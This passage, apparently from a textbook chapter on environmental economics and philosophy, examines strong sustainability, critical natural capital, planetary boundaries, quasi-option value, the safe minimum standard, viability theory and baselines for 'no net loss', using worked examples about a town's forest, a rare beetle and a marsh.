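Better statistics would fix many of the faults in existing studies, but they could not show how substitution works when a resource is nearly gone. Suppose an economist watches the economy in the table go from 100 units of the mineral to 99. The economy needs almost the same amount of capital in all three cases, but the mineral's relative price rises by about 1 per cent if the elasticity is 2, by 2 per cent if it is 1, and by 4 per cent if it is 0.5. With good price data, she can tell which elasticity applies around 100 units, but to work out what happens at 25 units or at 1, she has to assume that the elasticity stays the same.

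The ease of replacing nature with produced goods probably changes as nature becomes scarcer. Firms tend to make the easiest replacements first, and the World Bank cites a proof by Baumgärtner and colleagues (2015) that people become less willing to trade nature for produced goods as nature becomes scarcer. An ecosystem may also have a tipping point, beyond which a small further loss does sudden and lasting damage. Inventions, however, can make replacement easier. In the Canadian study, some elasticities tripled between the 1960s and the early 2000s. Nobody knows whether scarcity or invention will have the stronger effect for a resource that people have not come close to exhausting.

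Economists lack price data for much of nature. Nobody owns the atmosphere, the oceans or biodiversity, so firms often use them for free. Cohen and colleagues point out that researchers therefore rarely see how firms behave when these resources are scarce.

Places that have already exhausted a resource offer some evidence, but they can usually buy what they lack from elsewhere. Nauru's people can eat imported food although much of their island is bare rock, whereas the world as a whole has nowhere to import from. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cook who can vary the amounts of fish and breadcrumbs in a fishcake as long as there are fish. Once the species is extinct, the cook no longer has that choice, and it is too late to act on any evidence that breadcrumbs were a poor substitute.

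## Which parts of nature count as critical, and who decides?

Evidence from scarcity may come too late, so defenders of strong sustainability need to identify in advance the parts of nature with important functions that produced capital cannot take over. In 2003, Ekins and colleagues proposed a method for identifying this critical natural capital.

### From a forest to a sustainability gap

The method starts with a physical description of an ecosystem's air, water, land and habitats. For the forest in the town that wants a school, an ecologist would record the rainfall, the soil depth, the steepness of the slope, and the trees and animals.

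She then works out which functions these characteristics support. Ekins and colleagues sort these functions into four groups. Regulation functions keep natural processes going, as when roots hold soil in place, and people may overlook them until something goes wrong. Habitat functions give plants and animals somewhere to live and breed. Production functions supply things like timber, and information functions cover recreation, beauty, history and scientific study.

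The next step is to decide which functions matter most. Ekins and colleagues ask whether anything else could provide the same welfare, whether the loss would be irreversible, and whether it could bring "immoderate losses", meaning disastrous ones. The town's answers might look like this:

| What the forest does | Can anything else do it? | Is the loss reversible? | Could the loss be disastrous? | Critical? |
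|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the slope above the houses | No | No, once the soil has gone | Yes | Yes |
| Filters the drinking water | Yes, a treatment plant | Yes, over decades | Yes, without a plant | Not if the town can build a plant |
| Supplies timber | Yes, other forests | Yes | No | No |
| Shelters a beetle found nowhere else | No | No | Nobody knows | Unclear |

In the table, a function counts as critical only if it meets all three tests, which seems to be what Ekins and colleagues intended. If one test were enough, every species, including the beetle, would qualify because extinction is irreversible.

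Each critical function then needs a standard, either the minimum state of the natural capital or the maximum pressure it can bear. The standard might be the largest catch a fishery can sustain or the smallest area in which a rare bird can survive. Suppose engineers find that the slope needs 40 hectares of trees and only 34 remain. The 6-hectare shortfall is the sustainability gap. If replanting costs 20,000 euros a hectare and nothing cheaper would work, closing the gap costs 120,000 euros. A country can add up these costs and compare the total with its GDP.

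Unlike a wealth account, this sum allows no offsetting. A function that meets its standard adds zero, however far it exceeds the standard, so spare trees on one slope can't cancel a shortage on another. But the sum falls when replanting gets cheaper, even if nobody plants a tree. It also leaves out gaps that nobody can close, because they have no price. If saving a species would have cost 5 million euros and the species dies out, the sum falls by 5 million and the country appears to move closer to sustainability. Anyone using the sum therefore needs to see the physical gaps as well.

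Ekins and Alvaro Usubiaga-Liaño have since developed the method into the Environmental Sustainability Gap framework, whose indices score countries on how far they meet such standards. Averaging the scores again lets good results offset some of the bad ones, so good air quality can partly hide a failing fishery. The separate scores are therefore a better guide to what a country needs to repair.

### Does keeping separate records favour strong sustainability?

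Ekins and colleagues advise keeping separate records and presuming that nature is irreplaceable. They base this advice on the claim that an analyst who converts everything into money can never find out whether the assumption of weak sustainability was justified.

A money total can be checked against something outside itself. Economists have tested whether genuine savings predict later consumption, as in the study of 64 developing countries. If countries that replaced forests with factories had kept ending up poorer than their savings predicted, that would have been evidence against the assumption behind weak sustainability. However, these tests detect only losses that reduce consumption, and only after the damage is done.

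Separate records that list fewer trees and more school places still do not show whether the school has made up for the trees. To find out, somebody has to measure the function the trees served, for example by testing the water. A defender of weak sustainability can do this just as well, and the World Bank already publishes the quantities of many assets alongside its totals.

So the argument is a good reason to measure functions, but it does not show that replacement usually fails. The town also does not need the argument to decide what to do before the results come in. If felling would be irreversible and the town would lose little by waiting, it should wait, whichever assumption the analyst started with.

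### Daly's three rules

Daly (1990), in *Toward Some Operational Principles of Sustainable Development*, offered rules that a country could apply without surveying every function:

- **Renewable resources:** harvest only as fast as the stock regenerates.
- **Waste:** emit no more than ecosystems can absorb.
- **Non-renewable resources:** use them no faster than people create renewable substitutes.

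The rule for renewable resources does not determine how large the stock should be. The forest in the example with the saws grows by 24 units a year at a size of 4, and by 9 units at a size of 1. Villagers who cut exactly the annual growth follow the rule at either size. Daly recommended keeping the stock at the size that gives the largest sustainable annual profit.

He called the use of non-renewable resources under his third rule "quasi-sustainable", since nobody can burn oil and also keep it. He adopted a calculation by the economist Salah El Serafy, in which the owners of a deposit spend part of their yearly receipts and invest the rest in a renewable asset. By the time the deposit is empty, the asset should yield as much each year as they have been spending. If receipts are $R$ a year for $n$ years, and the renewable asset grows at the rate $g$, the owners must invest this much each year:

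$$\frac{R}{(1+g)^n}$$

If an oilfield earns 100 million euros a year for 20 years and invested money grows at 4 per cent, the owner must invest about 46 million a year and can spend the other 54 million. If the oil lasts 40 years, the required investment falls to 21 million. If it lasts 20 years but the invested money grows at only 2 per cent, the required investment rises to 67 million. This calculation assumes constant receipts, whereas Hartwick's islanders had to invest all their rent because the rent per unit rose at the interest rate.

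It is hard to decide what counts as a substitute. Daly asked whether money from oil must go into something similar, such as trees that people can turn into fuel, or whether any renewable project of equal value would do. He suggested trying the looser version first, but it would let an oil country invest in fisheries and leave its heirs with a good income but no fuel. Daly had moved to the stricter version by 1995, when he ruled out law schools as a replacement for oil. That version may be impossible to follow for minerals such as phosphorus, which no renewable resource can replace in growing wheat.

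Ekins and colleagues suggest keeping enough of each mineral to last a minimum number of years while people develop substitutes. Once reserves fall to that minimum, people may use only as much as they discover. This avoids a sudden end to supply, but discoveries will eventually run out too. Daly (2006), in *Sustainable Development*, accepted that "sustainable" cannot mean "forever", and asked people to be willing to share non-renewable resources over many generations.

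For some resources, the rule about waste takes effect first. Daly thought that ecosystems would run out of capacity to absorb waste from coal before people ran out of coal. He concluded that a country burning coal should invest mainly in absorbing carbon dioxide, for example by planting trees.

### Nine limits for the planet

In 2009 a team led by the environmental scientist Johan Rockström set limits of this kind, which they called planetary boundaries, for the whole planet. They chose nine processes that keep conditions on Earth stable, including climate, the ozone layer and the cycles of nitrogen and phosphorus. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) now publishes regular updates. According to its *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025), researchers measure each process by one or two quantities, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air.

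To set a limit, scientists who study planetary boundaries start from the stable conditions of roughly the past 12,000 years. They then estimate the range in which a change might become dangerous and put the boundary at the cautious end. For carbon dioxide, the boundary is 350 parts per million and the high-risk zone begins at 450. Crossing a boundary is therefore different from passing a tipping point. Smithsonian Magazine's *Earth Is on the Brink of Breaching a Seventh* explains that people can cross a boundary and recover, but the risk is higher while they are beyond it.

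In *On the Concept and Conservation of Critical Natural Capital*, the philosopher DesRoches (2020) reprints the original figures from 2009, when the carbon dioxide concentration was 387 parts per million, 37 above the boundary of 350. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* gives the recent concentration as 423, so this sustainability gap has almost doubled to 73.

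People have crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, according to the latest count. PIK's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025) lists climate change, the integrity of the living world, land use, fresh water, nutrient cycles, "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals, and ocean acidification, which was first counted as crossed in 2025. Only ozone depletion and airborne particles remain within safe limits. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries*, a page updated in June 2026, still gives seven.

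In the 2009 figures, people had crossed the boundaries for climate, biodiversity and nitrogen. The rise from three to seven partly reflects better measurement, because in 2009 nobody had yet quantified the limit for chemical pollution. A count also gives a process just beyond its boundary the same weight as one far beyond it. Species, for example, are dying out about ten times faster than the safe rate, according to Down To Earth.

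Global limits also do little to help the town, because a limit on how much of the world's forest people may clear does not determine who must keep their trees.

### Conditions for staying alive

Rockström's team chose processes that keep the planet stable, whereas *Some Truths Don't Matter* (DesRoches, 2019) starts from what a person needs to go on existing. It defines an environmental condition as critical for someone, at a given time and place, if removing it while everything else stayed the same would soon end her existence. Oxygen and a minimum of drinkable water are obvious examples.

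His 2020 paper expresses this as a causal model. Each condition $X_i$ is 1 if the environment meets it and 0 if not. The environment can support the person only if $Y$ is 1:

$$Y = \min(X_1, X_2, \dots, X_n)$$

Extra water can't make up for a lack of oxygen, because $Y$ is zero if any input is zero. But if chemists invented a liquid, $T$, that the body could use exactly as it uses water, $\max(X_5, T)$ would replace $X_5$ (water) in the model, and water would no longer be critical. So what counts as critical depends on technology as well as biology. DesRoches adds that a full substitute must leave the person at least as well off as before.

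DesRoches does not think that Daly's argument about sawmills and forests establishes strong sustainability. People need both tools and materials, but better techniques might let them make the same goods with far less wood. He thinks the survival conditions are a better argument for strong sustainability. Some almost certainly exist, so strong sustainability is probably true. But he thinks this may not matter for policy, because no defender of weak sustainability would recommend destroying something without which there could be no production and no welfare.

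In the 2020 paper, DesRoches adds that weak sustainability seems false if it means that people need not preserve anything in particular. The two conclusions are compatible, because an economist may hold a mistaken general theory and still vote for every measure that protects the oxygen supply.

DesRoches is right that both sides would oppose the complete loss of such a condition, but governments usually have to decide about partial losses. People who agree that they need a stable climate can still disagree about how much warming is acceptable and when to act. Beckerman trusted rising prices to bring substitutes in time. In reply, Hormio (2017) points out in *Climate change mitigation, sustainability and non-substitutability* that some changes in ecosystems may come too suddenly for markets to respond, especially when what is being lost has no price.

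Hormio also argues that whether something is replaceable depends partly on earlier choices. Solar power can replace coal only if somebody has paid to develop it and build the infrastructure. A government that waits for evidence of a substitute may therefore prevent one from being developed. This argument seems the best answer to DesRoches, because the two sides would differ on this policy even if they agreed about every survival condition.

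His definition also becomes less precise when he extends it from one person to a group. A condition is then critical if degrading it beyond a scientific threshold creates a non-trivial chance that some members will die. In a city of a million people, even a small increase in air pollution will probably kill somebody. What counts as critical therefore depends almost entirely on where scientists set the threshold, and they cannot set it without judging how much risk is acceptable.

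### Stone walls and sacred groves

If nature counts as critical only when people need it to survive, Zwarthoed's world of plastic trees has lost nothing critical, because machines keep its inhabitants alive. Anyone who thinks the inhabitants have lost something important needs a broader definition of critical nature.

Ekins and colleagues define critical nature broadly. Most of their seven principles of sustainability concern life support, resources and pollution, but one requires people to preserve landscapes that are special for their rarity, beauty, or cultural or spiritual associations. Their framework even includes stone walls, which are part of a landscape although people built them. English Nature, then the government's conservation agency for England, also used a broad definition. To count as critical, something had to be highly valued and either essential to health, essential to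 life-support systems or irreplaceable in practice, for instance because of its age, so an ancient wood could qualify even if nobody's life depended on it.

Choosing these places is harder than setting a limit on pollution. Ekins and colleagues cite a list of criteria that includes rarity, historical continuity, accessibility and popularity. A remote valley might score well on rarity but badly on accessibility. Nobody can calculate a minimum amount of beauty, so they suggest recording whether a function is getting better or worse when it has no clear standard.

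DesRoches objects that if high value is enough, any part of nature becomes critical as soon as somebody values it highly. He prefers a definition that requires people both to need the thing in order to exist and to value it highly. This would exclude a sacred grove. It would also have excluded the ozone layer before anyone knew what it did, because people could not yet have valued its protection.

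It would be better to keep two lists, one of what people cannot survive without and one of what a community refuses to trade. Scientists can draw up most of the first, although someone else must help decide how much risk to accept. Only the community can draw up the second, and its reasons may have little to do with options or survival. Hormio cites the philosopher John O'Neill, who observes that people want to pass on particular things, such as this building or that work of art. Ekins and colleagues accept that even when scientists agree on a standard, how much priority to give it is "a fundamentally political choice".

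### Uncertain limits and disputed values

One objection is that nobody knows exactly where the limits are. The town's engineers might say 40 hectares when the slope needs 30 or 50. In *Natural Capital and Sustainable Development*, Costanza and Daly (1992) concede that a smaller stock of natural capital might be sustainable, but they would allow no further decline because of this uncertainty and the serious consequences of guessing wrong.

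This justifies a margin of safety, such as economists' safe minimum standard, but not the proposed rule of protecting the total stock of natural capital at today's level. That level may be more than people need or already too little.

Beckerman also distrusted people who claim to know what is good for others, and he thought economists show humility by relying on individual preferences. Daly replied that ecological sustainability and social justice are objective values, which merely asserts what Beckerman doubted. He was more persuasive in observing that prices leave out the demand of future generations and depend on how wealth is distributed today. An economist who relies on prices has therefore also chosen whose wishes count. Hormio argues that anyone who proposes a list should give reasons for it and let the public judge those reasons. This procedure is fair to the living but, like Norton's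 deliberation, leaves out future people.

### Must critical things have infinite value?

If a thing is truly irreplaceable, it may seem that no price could be high enough. The ecological economist Joshua Farley has argued that critical natural capital has infinite value once it falls below a certain threshold. DesRoches shows why this fails as a guide to decisions. Suppose the loss of the ozone layer is infinitely bad. Doing nothing carries a 95 per cent chance of losing it, and intervening cuts the chance to 1 per cent. The expected values are

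$$0.95 \times (-\infty) = 0.01 \times (-\infty) = -\infty$$

so the calculation gives no reason to intervene. For the same reason, a carbon dioxide concentration of 551 parts per million would be no worse than 351, since both are above the boundary.

DesRoches's solution is to make infinite value relative. Saving half the ozone layer and saving all of it are both infinitely better than losing it, so nobody should risk losing it completely to save all of it rather than half. But if the worst possible result is that a quarter survives, a small risk of that may be worth taking. This method also favours a 1 per cent chance of disaster over a 95 per cent chance.

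If saving the ozone layer is infinitely more important than ordinary goods, then any increase in its chance of survival, however small, justifies giving up any amount of those goods. For example, a government would have to close its schools if doing so reduced the risk of losing the ozone layer from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

Ekins and colleagues have a more practical answer. Their standards define what sustainability requires, but a government may choose to fall short of them to pursue other goals. The method is meant to make that choice visible. If the government decides to meet a standard, it can look for the cheapest way to do so. Ekins and colleagues are less flexible about dangerous technologies, which they think people should give up "at whatever level of risk" if the possible damage is serious and lasting. Taken literally, that rule has the same problem as infinite value.

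Hormio cites an estimate that the present generation would sacrifice less to limit climate change than governments had recently spent on rescuing banks. This low cost is a strong reason to act on the climate, but it doesn't show what people should do about a critical function that would cost far more to protect.

### Beetles and motorists

Beckerman charged that strong sustainability puts every species before the poor, and his example was beetles, of which there are several million species. Hormio replies, much as Daly did, that strong sustainability need not protect everything. She would protect life-supporting functions, such as climate regulation and clean water, and let people harvest other resources no faster than they can regrow. Beckerman had also asked for a rule that separates what must be protected from the rest. The three tests of Ekins and colleagues partly provide one, but they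 do not settle the case of the town's beetle. Ekins and colleagues acknowledge that some species are probably redundant, but scientists often can't tell in advance which ones.

Neumayer made a similar complaint about arguments from justice. He thought economic activity would virtually have to stop if compensating future generations could never justify harming them. Hormio shows that Neumayer had misread Barry, who was writing about gratuitous harm. In Barry's example, a donor who pays to rebuild a dangerous road junction, saving two lives a year, may not then shoot one motorist a year and claim to have done good overall. Barry accepted that people can't avoid using up some resources, and he asked only that they compensate those who come later.

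Hormio would allow most such exchanges, including turning natural capital into medical advances or education for girls. She makes an exception for the stability of the climate, because she thinks no amount of medicine or education could make up for its loss. Under the same approach, the town could sell timber from level ground to pay for its school, as long as it replanted the six missing hectares on the slope.

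## How much should be kept when future needs and dangers are unknown?

Ekins and colleagues' three tests do not settle the case of the town's beetle, because nobody knows how much harm its loss would do. One answer is to wait until somebody finds out. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) first worked out what such waiting is worth. Henry's case was a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with average values make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

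### What is it worth to wait for the facts?

Suppose the beetle lives only in a hollow where the town could build holiday cabins. The cabins would earn 24 million euros in all, 10 million in the next ten years and 14 million after that. Left alone, the hollow earns nothing for ten years, but biologists see a 40 per cent chance that the beetle produces a useful drug, which would make the hollow worth 50 million from then on. If there is no drug, the hollow will be worth nothing left alone, but the town could still build the cabins in ten years and earn the later 14 million. If the town builds now, the beetle dies out.

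If nobody will learn anything about the drug in those ten years, keeping the hollow is worth 40 per cent of 50 million, which is 20 million. The town should build. If the biologists will have their answer by then, the town can keep the hollow if the drug works and build if it doesn't:

$$0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 14 = 28.4$$

Now the town should wait. The difference between 28.4 million and 20 million is the quasi-option value, the value of keeping the choice open until the town learns whether the beetle is useful. Here it is 8.4 million, because there is a 60 per cent chance that the beetle proves useless and the town earns 14 million it would otherwise have given up.

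Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates this figure, the value of learning, from the amount by which waiting beats building now, which is only 4.4 million. The names are confusing because the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value in a way that gives 4.4 million. The difference matters when building is the better choice. If the cabins earned 34 million in all, with 20 million in the first ten years, the town should build at once, yet the value of learning would still be 8.4 million. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traced an earlier dispute to this confusion and explained that irreversibility counts against building, but other benefits can outweigh it.

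They also described the 8.4 million as a tax. A planner who ignores learning compares 24 with 20 and builds. If she subtracts 8.4 from the cabins' earnings, she compares 15.6 with 20 and correctly decides not to build. But nobody can calculate the tax without first analysing the whole decision, so an accountant can't look up a forest's quasi-option value and add it to a wealth account.

### When waiting does not pay

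The argument for waiting depends on learning the facts in time. Waiting is better than building only if the biologists have more than about a 48 per cent chance of finishing within ten years.

Delay can also do lasting harm. In the example, building now is the better choice if waiting would do more than 4.4 million worth of harm. If the cabins were meant to pay for the school, ten years of pupils would go without it. The OECD chapter gives the example of a government that postpones climate controls. It avoids sinking money into measures it may not need, but the planet keeps warming while it waits, and some of that damage is permanent.

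Sometimes people can learn only by building. An oil company, for example, may have to drill a well off the coast of California to find out whether a geological structure contains oil. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development, but they did not think such cases were typical, because uncertainty about nature usually calls for scientific research, which doesn't require building anything. Even where people can learn only by building, they added, the right amount to build depends on how much a little development would reveal. Building the cabins might also create new choices. If the cabins brought a road that later let the town start businesses worth another 5 million, building now would be worth 29 million and waiting 28.4 million.

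All this assumes that the town must build on the whole hollow or none of it. When people can choose how much to develop, uncertainty does not always favour developing less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours developing less in more cases than economists had recognised, but not where people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

Few studies have measured how much uncertainty about the future should affect conservation decisions. The OECD chapter describes one by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more came to over 75 per cent of what they would pay on average.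 Here quasi-option value counts against immediate environmental action, because it favours whichever choice people can still change later, and money spent on a lake is hard to get back.

### A minimum to keep without knowing the odds

The town needed biologists who could put the chance of a drug at 40 per cent, but nobody can estimate that chance for most species. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, cited an estimate of 10 million species and subspecies, 8.5 million of them still undiscovered. Chemists had screened about 2 per cent of flowering plants for alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes morphine and quinine. Some American states had paid bounties for killing horseshoe crabs before medical researchers found that the crabs could help detect bacterial toxins.

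Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, a resource economist, proposed a rule for such cases, the safe minimum standard of conservation. Some renewable resources have a critical zone, in which so little is left that halting or reversing the decline would be uneconomical. The standard is to keep the resource out of that zone. For a species, this means keeping enough animals and habitat to make extinction very unlikely. Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, added the condition that most later writers use, which is to avoid extinction unless the social costs of doing so are "unacceptably large".

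Bishop's main case was the California condor, a vulture with about 50 survivors in 1977. Its last major nesting area looked promising for oil and gas, and drilling there would almost certainly have wiped it out. He thought nobody could estimate what the condor would be worth in a century, so he did not try. Under the standard, a government asks how much it would cost not to drill and whether that is too much.

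The safe minimum standard first drew support from game theory, in particular the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard* (Ready and Bishop, 1991) showed that this support was unreliable, because two equally plausible games give opposite answers. Suppose a species costs 10 million to keep, and a disease will do 100 million of damage if there is no cure.

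| What nobody knows | Worst loss if people keep the species | Worst loss if it dies out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the disease will come (the species is known to hold a cure) | 10 | 100 | Keep it |
| Whether the species holds a cure (the disease is already here) | 110 | 100 | Let it die out |

In the bottom row, the worst case is paying to preserve the species and getting no cure. The decision depends on which fact is uncertain, and both facts are uncertain for an unstudied beetle.

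Without game theory, the standard rests on caution and on fairness to later generations. It then matters that nobody has defined "unacceptably large", because a government that wants the oil can call any cost unacceptable. Bishop answered that the limit is a question of how to share burdens between generations, which economists can't settle by calculation. In *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, Bishop and Scott add that the standard works as a soft constraint. It shows what the living would save by leaving their successors with the uncertainty, so that citizens can judge whether the saving is a good enough reason to do so. They cite Randall and Farmer, who wanted the standard to trigger an "extraordinary decision process" before anyone could relax it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts it as a gain whenever society gives up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity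 for a dollar's worth of minced beef, but under the standard such trades are no longer routine.

The standard assigns the burden of proof reasonably. It helps with decisions when protection is cheap, because the unknown benefits of saving a species are more likely to exceed a low cost. When protection is expensive, the standard requires a serious debate but offers little guidance on how to resolve it.

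### States from which every need can still be met

The safe minimum standard concerns the survival of a resource, but people usually need more than that from a fishery. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics, starts from minimum requirements and works back to the stocks that can meet them. The viability kernel is the set of states from which people can meet all the requirements forever, if they choose the right actions.

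Take a fishery in which a stock of size $N$ grows each year by

$$0.4N\left(1 - \frac{N}{100}\right)$$

If a village needs a catch of 6.4 a year, it needs a stock of at least 20, because a stock of 20 grows by exactly 6.4 a year. A smaller stock grows by less than the village takes, so it shrinks and then grows by even less.

| Catch the village needs each year | Smallest stock that can supply it forever |
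|---|---|
| 3.6 | 10 |
| 6.4 | 20 |
| 9.6 | 40 |
| 10 | 50 |
| More than 10 | None |

The critical level of a stock therefore depends on how much people demand from it. A fish stock of 30 is safe for a village that needs 6.4 a year, but a village that needs 9.6 would run short in the tenth year. Biologists can estimate the growth formula, but they can't say how much fish the village ought to have.

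Requirements can also conflict. Suppose the villagers want to keep a colony of seals that needs a stock of at least 70. They can have either the seals or a catch of 9.6, but not both, because a stock of 70 grows by only 8.4 and larger stocks grow more slowly. A set of minimums may therefore have an empty kernel even when each minimum is feasible on its own.

Vincent Martinet and Luc Doyen applied this approach in 2007 to an economy like Hartwick's island, setting minimums for both consumption and the resource left in the ground. If the islanders must leave 12.5 of their original 62.5 units of mineral untouched, the most they can consume forever falls from 4 units a year to about 3.8. The approach can therefore include both weak and strong sustainability, since machines may replace the mineral only until the required minimum is reached.

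Nature also varies from year to year, so nobody can guarantee a minimum. Stefan Baumgärtner and Martin Quaas proposed in 2009 that strong sustainability under uncertainty should mean keeping each part of the system viable with a sufficiently high probability. In the fishery, suppose disease halves the growth in some years and the village needs a catch of 6.4 every year. A stock of 20 would fall to 16.8 after one bad year, and its growth could then no longer keep up with the catch. A stock of 30 would survive three bad years in a row. A long enough run of bad years would wipe out any stock, so the village has to judge what probability of survival is "sufficiently high", and over how long, just as Bishop's rule required a judgement about what was "unacceptably large".

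A community outside the kernel may still be able to get back in. In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) drew on ideas such as planetary boundaries to classify states by which others people can reach from them, with or without leaving the desirable region on the way. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) restates this classification in terms of viability kernels and capture basins. A capture basin is the set of states from which people can reach a given target. The village with a stock of 30 that needs 9.6 is outside the kernel but can still return. If it goes without fish for two years, the stock will grow to about 48, which is enough to meet its need indefinitely. Otherwise, it will lose the fishery within a decade.

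People can use the kernel to work out how much to keep once they know what they need. If today's villagers need 6.4 a year but their heirs may need 9.6, a stock of 40 can meet either need. A stock of 20 is just enough for today's villagers, who can't build it up to 40 without going short because they eat all of each year's growth. So a community that keeps only the minimum for its own needs also sets the most its heirs can have, unless someone goes short later.

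### Spare species and unknown tastes

One objection to saving species for their option value is that one more species may be worth little. Even with assumptions that favoured conservation, Simpson and Craft (1996), cited by Bishop and Scott, valued a further species at only about 33,000 dollars for drug research. By that standard, a 40 per cent chance of a drug worth 50 million would be extraordinary for an unstudied beetle. Ecosystems also have redundant species, and by one estimate can lose 20 to 50 per cent of their species before the losses threaten the system itself.

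The philosopher Erik Persson cites that estimate but argues in *Option Value, Substitutable Species, and Ecosystem Services* (2016) that a species is still valuable as an alternative even if other species can replace it. When overfishing made cod scarce, shoppers could buy other fish, and he thinks they were lucky to have the choice. Unlike quasi-option value, this benefit does not depend on anyone learning anything in the meantime. A second pollinator is useful if the first dies out. Persson would not rank substitutes by how well they do the job today, because an inferior pollinator may become the best one when the climate changes. He accepts that, other things being equal, a replaceable species is never worth as much as an irreplaceable one.

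A difficulty for this defence is that projects that destroy species also create options, because they earn money that people can spend on almost anything. Persson replies that a fisherman who sells the last cod has more choices himself, but everyone, including him, now has one fewer thing to buy. He also thinks ten new car models would not add more options than the loss of one species removes, because a firm can launch a car later whereas extinction is permanent, and because species support long chains of other things that people value. Wild bees, for example, pollinate many of the crops that feed people.

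Persson's conclusion that replaceable species are typically worth much more than whatever threatens them is too strong. He offers no estimates, and he compares species with cars, which are easy to outweigh. A vaccine would be harder to outweigh, because it also supports nearly everything else people value and the deaths of those waiting for it are irreversible. The value of a spare also falls as the number of spares rises, so the argument is strong for a second species of pollinator but rather weak for a fortieth. In Figge's portfolio with unrelated yields, adding a second form of capital cuts the variance from 10 to 5, but adding a tenth cuts it only from about 1.1 to 1.

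In *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, a doctoral thesis in political theory, Westeren (2025) starts from what future people might care about. He treats letting something disappear as an investment whose return is the money saved on conservation, and asks what people might later learn that would make them regret it. The thing might turn out to be useful, later people might want it for reasons nobody has today, or they might discover that it had been valuable all along. Westeren thinks writers on biodiversity neglect the last two possibilities and overlook landscapes, buildings and ways of life, which can also be lost for good. Some economists had already considered changing tastes. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) found that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful reason to conserve, and under some conditions has the same effect as a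 lower discount rate.

Heirs who adapt to whatever they inherit are a problem for this argument, as they were for Zwarthoed. Westeren answers that people under repressive governments go on valuing what the government has banned, often suffering greatly for it. But they usually know what they are missing, whereas people born long after a songbird species died out may never think of it.

The waiting also has no clear end. The town can decide once the biologists report on the beetle in ten years, but it can never learn all future tastes, because there will always be later people whose tastes nobody knows yet. Each generation that keeps the hollow for this reason makes the same sacrifice and passes the same choice to the next. Westeren considers what is lost by waiting and would let something go when the loss is too great, so he needs some way of choosing what to keep.

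He answers that people should keep a variety of things that differ in the properties for which someone might value them, and spread them around the world so that people can experience them. He would keep both the chalk cliffs of Dover and the Hungarian steppe, but he sees no need to keep every steppe. The last example of a kind deserves special protection, though less if something very similar survives. On this approach, the town should find out what other beetles there are before it decides about the cabins. Losing the hollow's beetle would narrow the heirs' choices very little if it has forty close relatives in the next valley, but the town has a much stronger reason to build somewhere else if the beetle is the last of its family.

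## From what starting point should a loss be measured?

Most losses are harder to identify than the loss of the beetle in the town's hollow, which will either survive or die out. A forest or a fish stock can be smaller than one baseline and larger than another, so people have to choose a baseline before they can say whether they have kept it.

Suppose a region has 1,000 hectares of marsh. A century ago it had 2,000, and farmers are draining 2 per cent of the remainder every year. The government promises "no net loss" of marsh over the next 20 years. If it means no loss compared with today, the region must still have 1,000 hectares at the end. If it means no loss compared with a century ago, the region must have 2,000. If it means no loss compared with what would have happened anyway, the number of hectares needed is only

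$$1000 \times 0.98^{20} \approx 668$$

The government could also choose a baseline that doesn't depend on a date or a forecast. Ecologists could describe a marsh that people have hardly disturbed and measure how close the region's marsh comes to it. Or engineers could work out how much marsh the towns downstream need for flood protection, which in this example is 800 hectares.

| Baseline | Marsh needed after 20 years | What the region may do | What it may not do |
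|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 1,000 hectares | Keep its drained farmland, and drain more if it creates as much marsh elsewhere | Let the total fall, whatever the cause |
| Past state | 2,000 hectares | Use any land that it does not need for restoring marsh | Keep its drained farmland, unless it creates as much marsh elsewhere |
| Projected path | 668 hectares | Lose a third of its marsh | Lose marsh faster than 2 per cent a year |
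| Ecological reference condition | No fixed area, but a quality close to that of an undisturbed marsh | Use the marsh in ways that leave it nearly natural | Alter it further, even for a good purpose |
| Standard for a function | 800 hectares | Drain 200 hectares for any purpose | Drain more, unless something else stops the floods |

The first three figures differ by a factor of three, although the facts about the marsh are undisputed. *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* (Bull, Gordon and colleagues, 2014) describes the choice of baseline as ultimately a value judgement.

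### No net loss compared with what?

Politicians have used the phrase "no net loss" since George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign. *The many meanings of no net loss in environmental policy* (Maron, Brownlie and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 80 countries have policies that require or allow developers to reach this goal through offsets, which are gains in one place that make up for damage in another. Maron and colleagues reviewed prominent policies and found little evidence that these policies specify in any detail the baseline against which a loss is measured.

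Some developers create new habitat, but many protect existing habitat and claim credit for the loss they have prevented. Suppose a new port destroys 100 hectares of the marsh. Farmers would have drained 33 of those within 20 years anyway, so the port causes a loss of 67. If the developer permanently protects another 201 hectares, a third of which farmers would also have drained, this saves 67 and offsets the loss. After 20 years, the region has 668 hectares of marsh, made up of the 201 protected hectares and 467 others. The marsh has shrunk by a third, but the port has caused no net loss because farmers would have drained that much without it.

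Maron and colleagues think this baseline is reasonable for a single project, because the port's developer is not responsible for what the farmers do. It makes little sense for a promise about a whole region, because most people would take such a promise to mean that the decline will stop. A government that makes both promises has to close the 332-hectare gap with public money. Simmonds (2019) notes that governments almost never design offsets to match their own national or regional targets.

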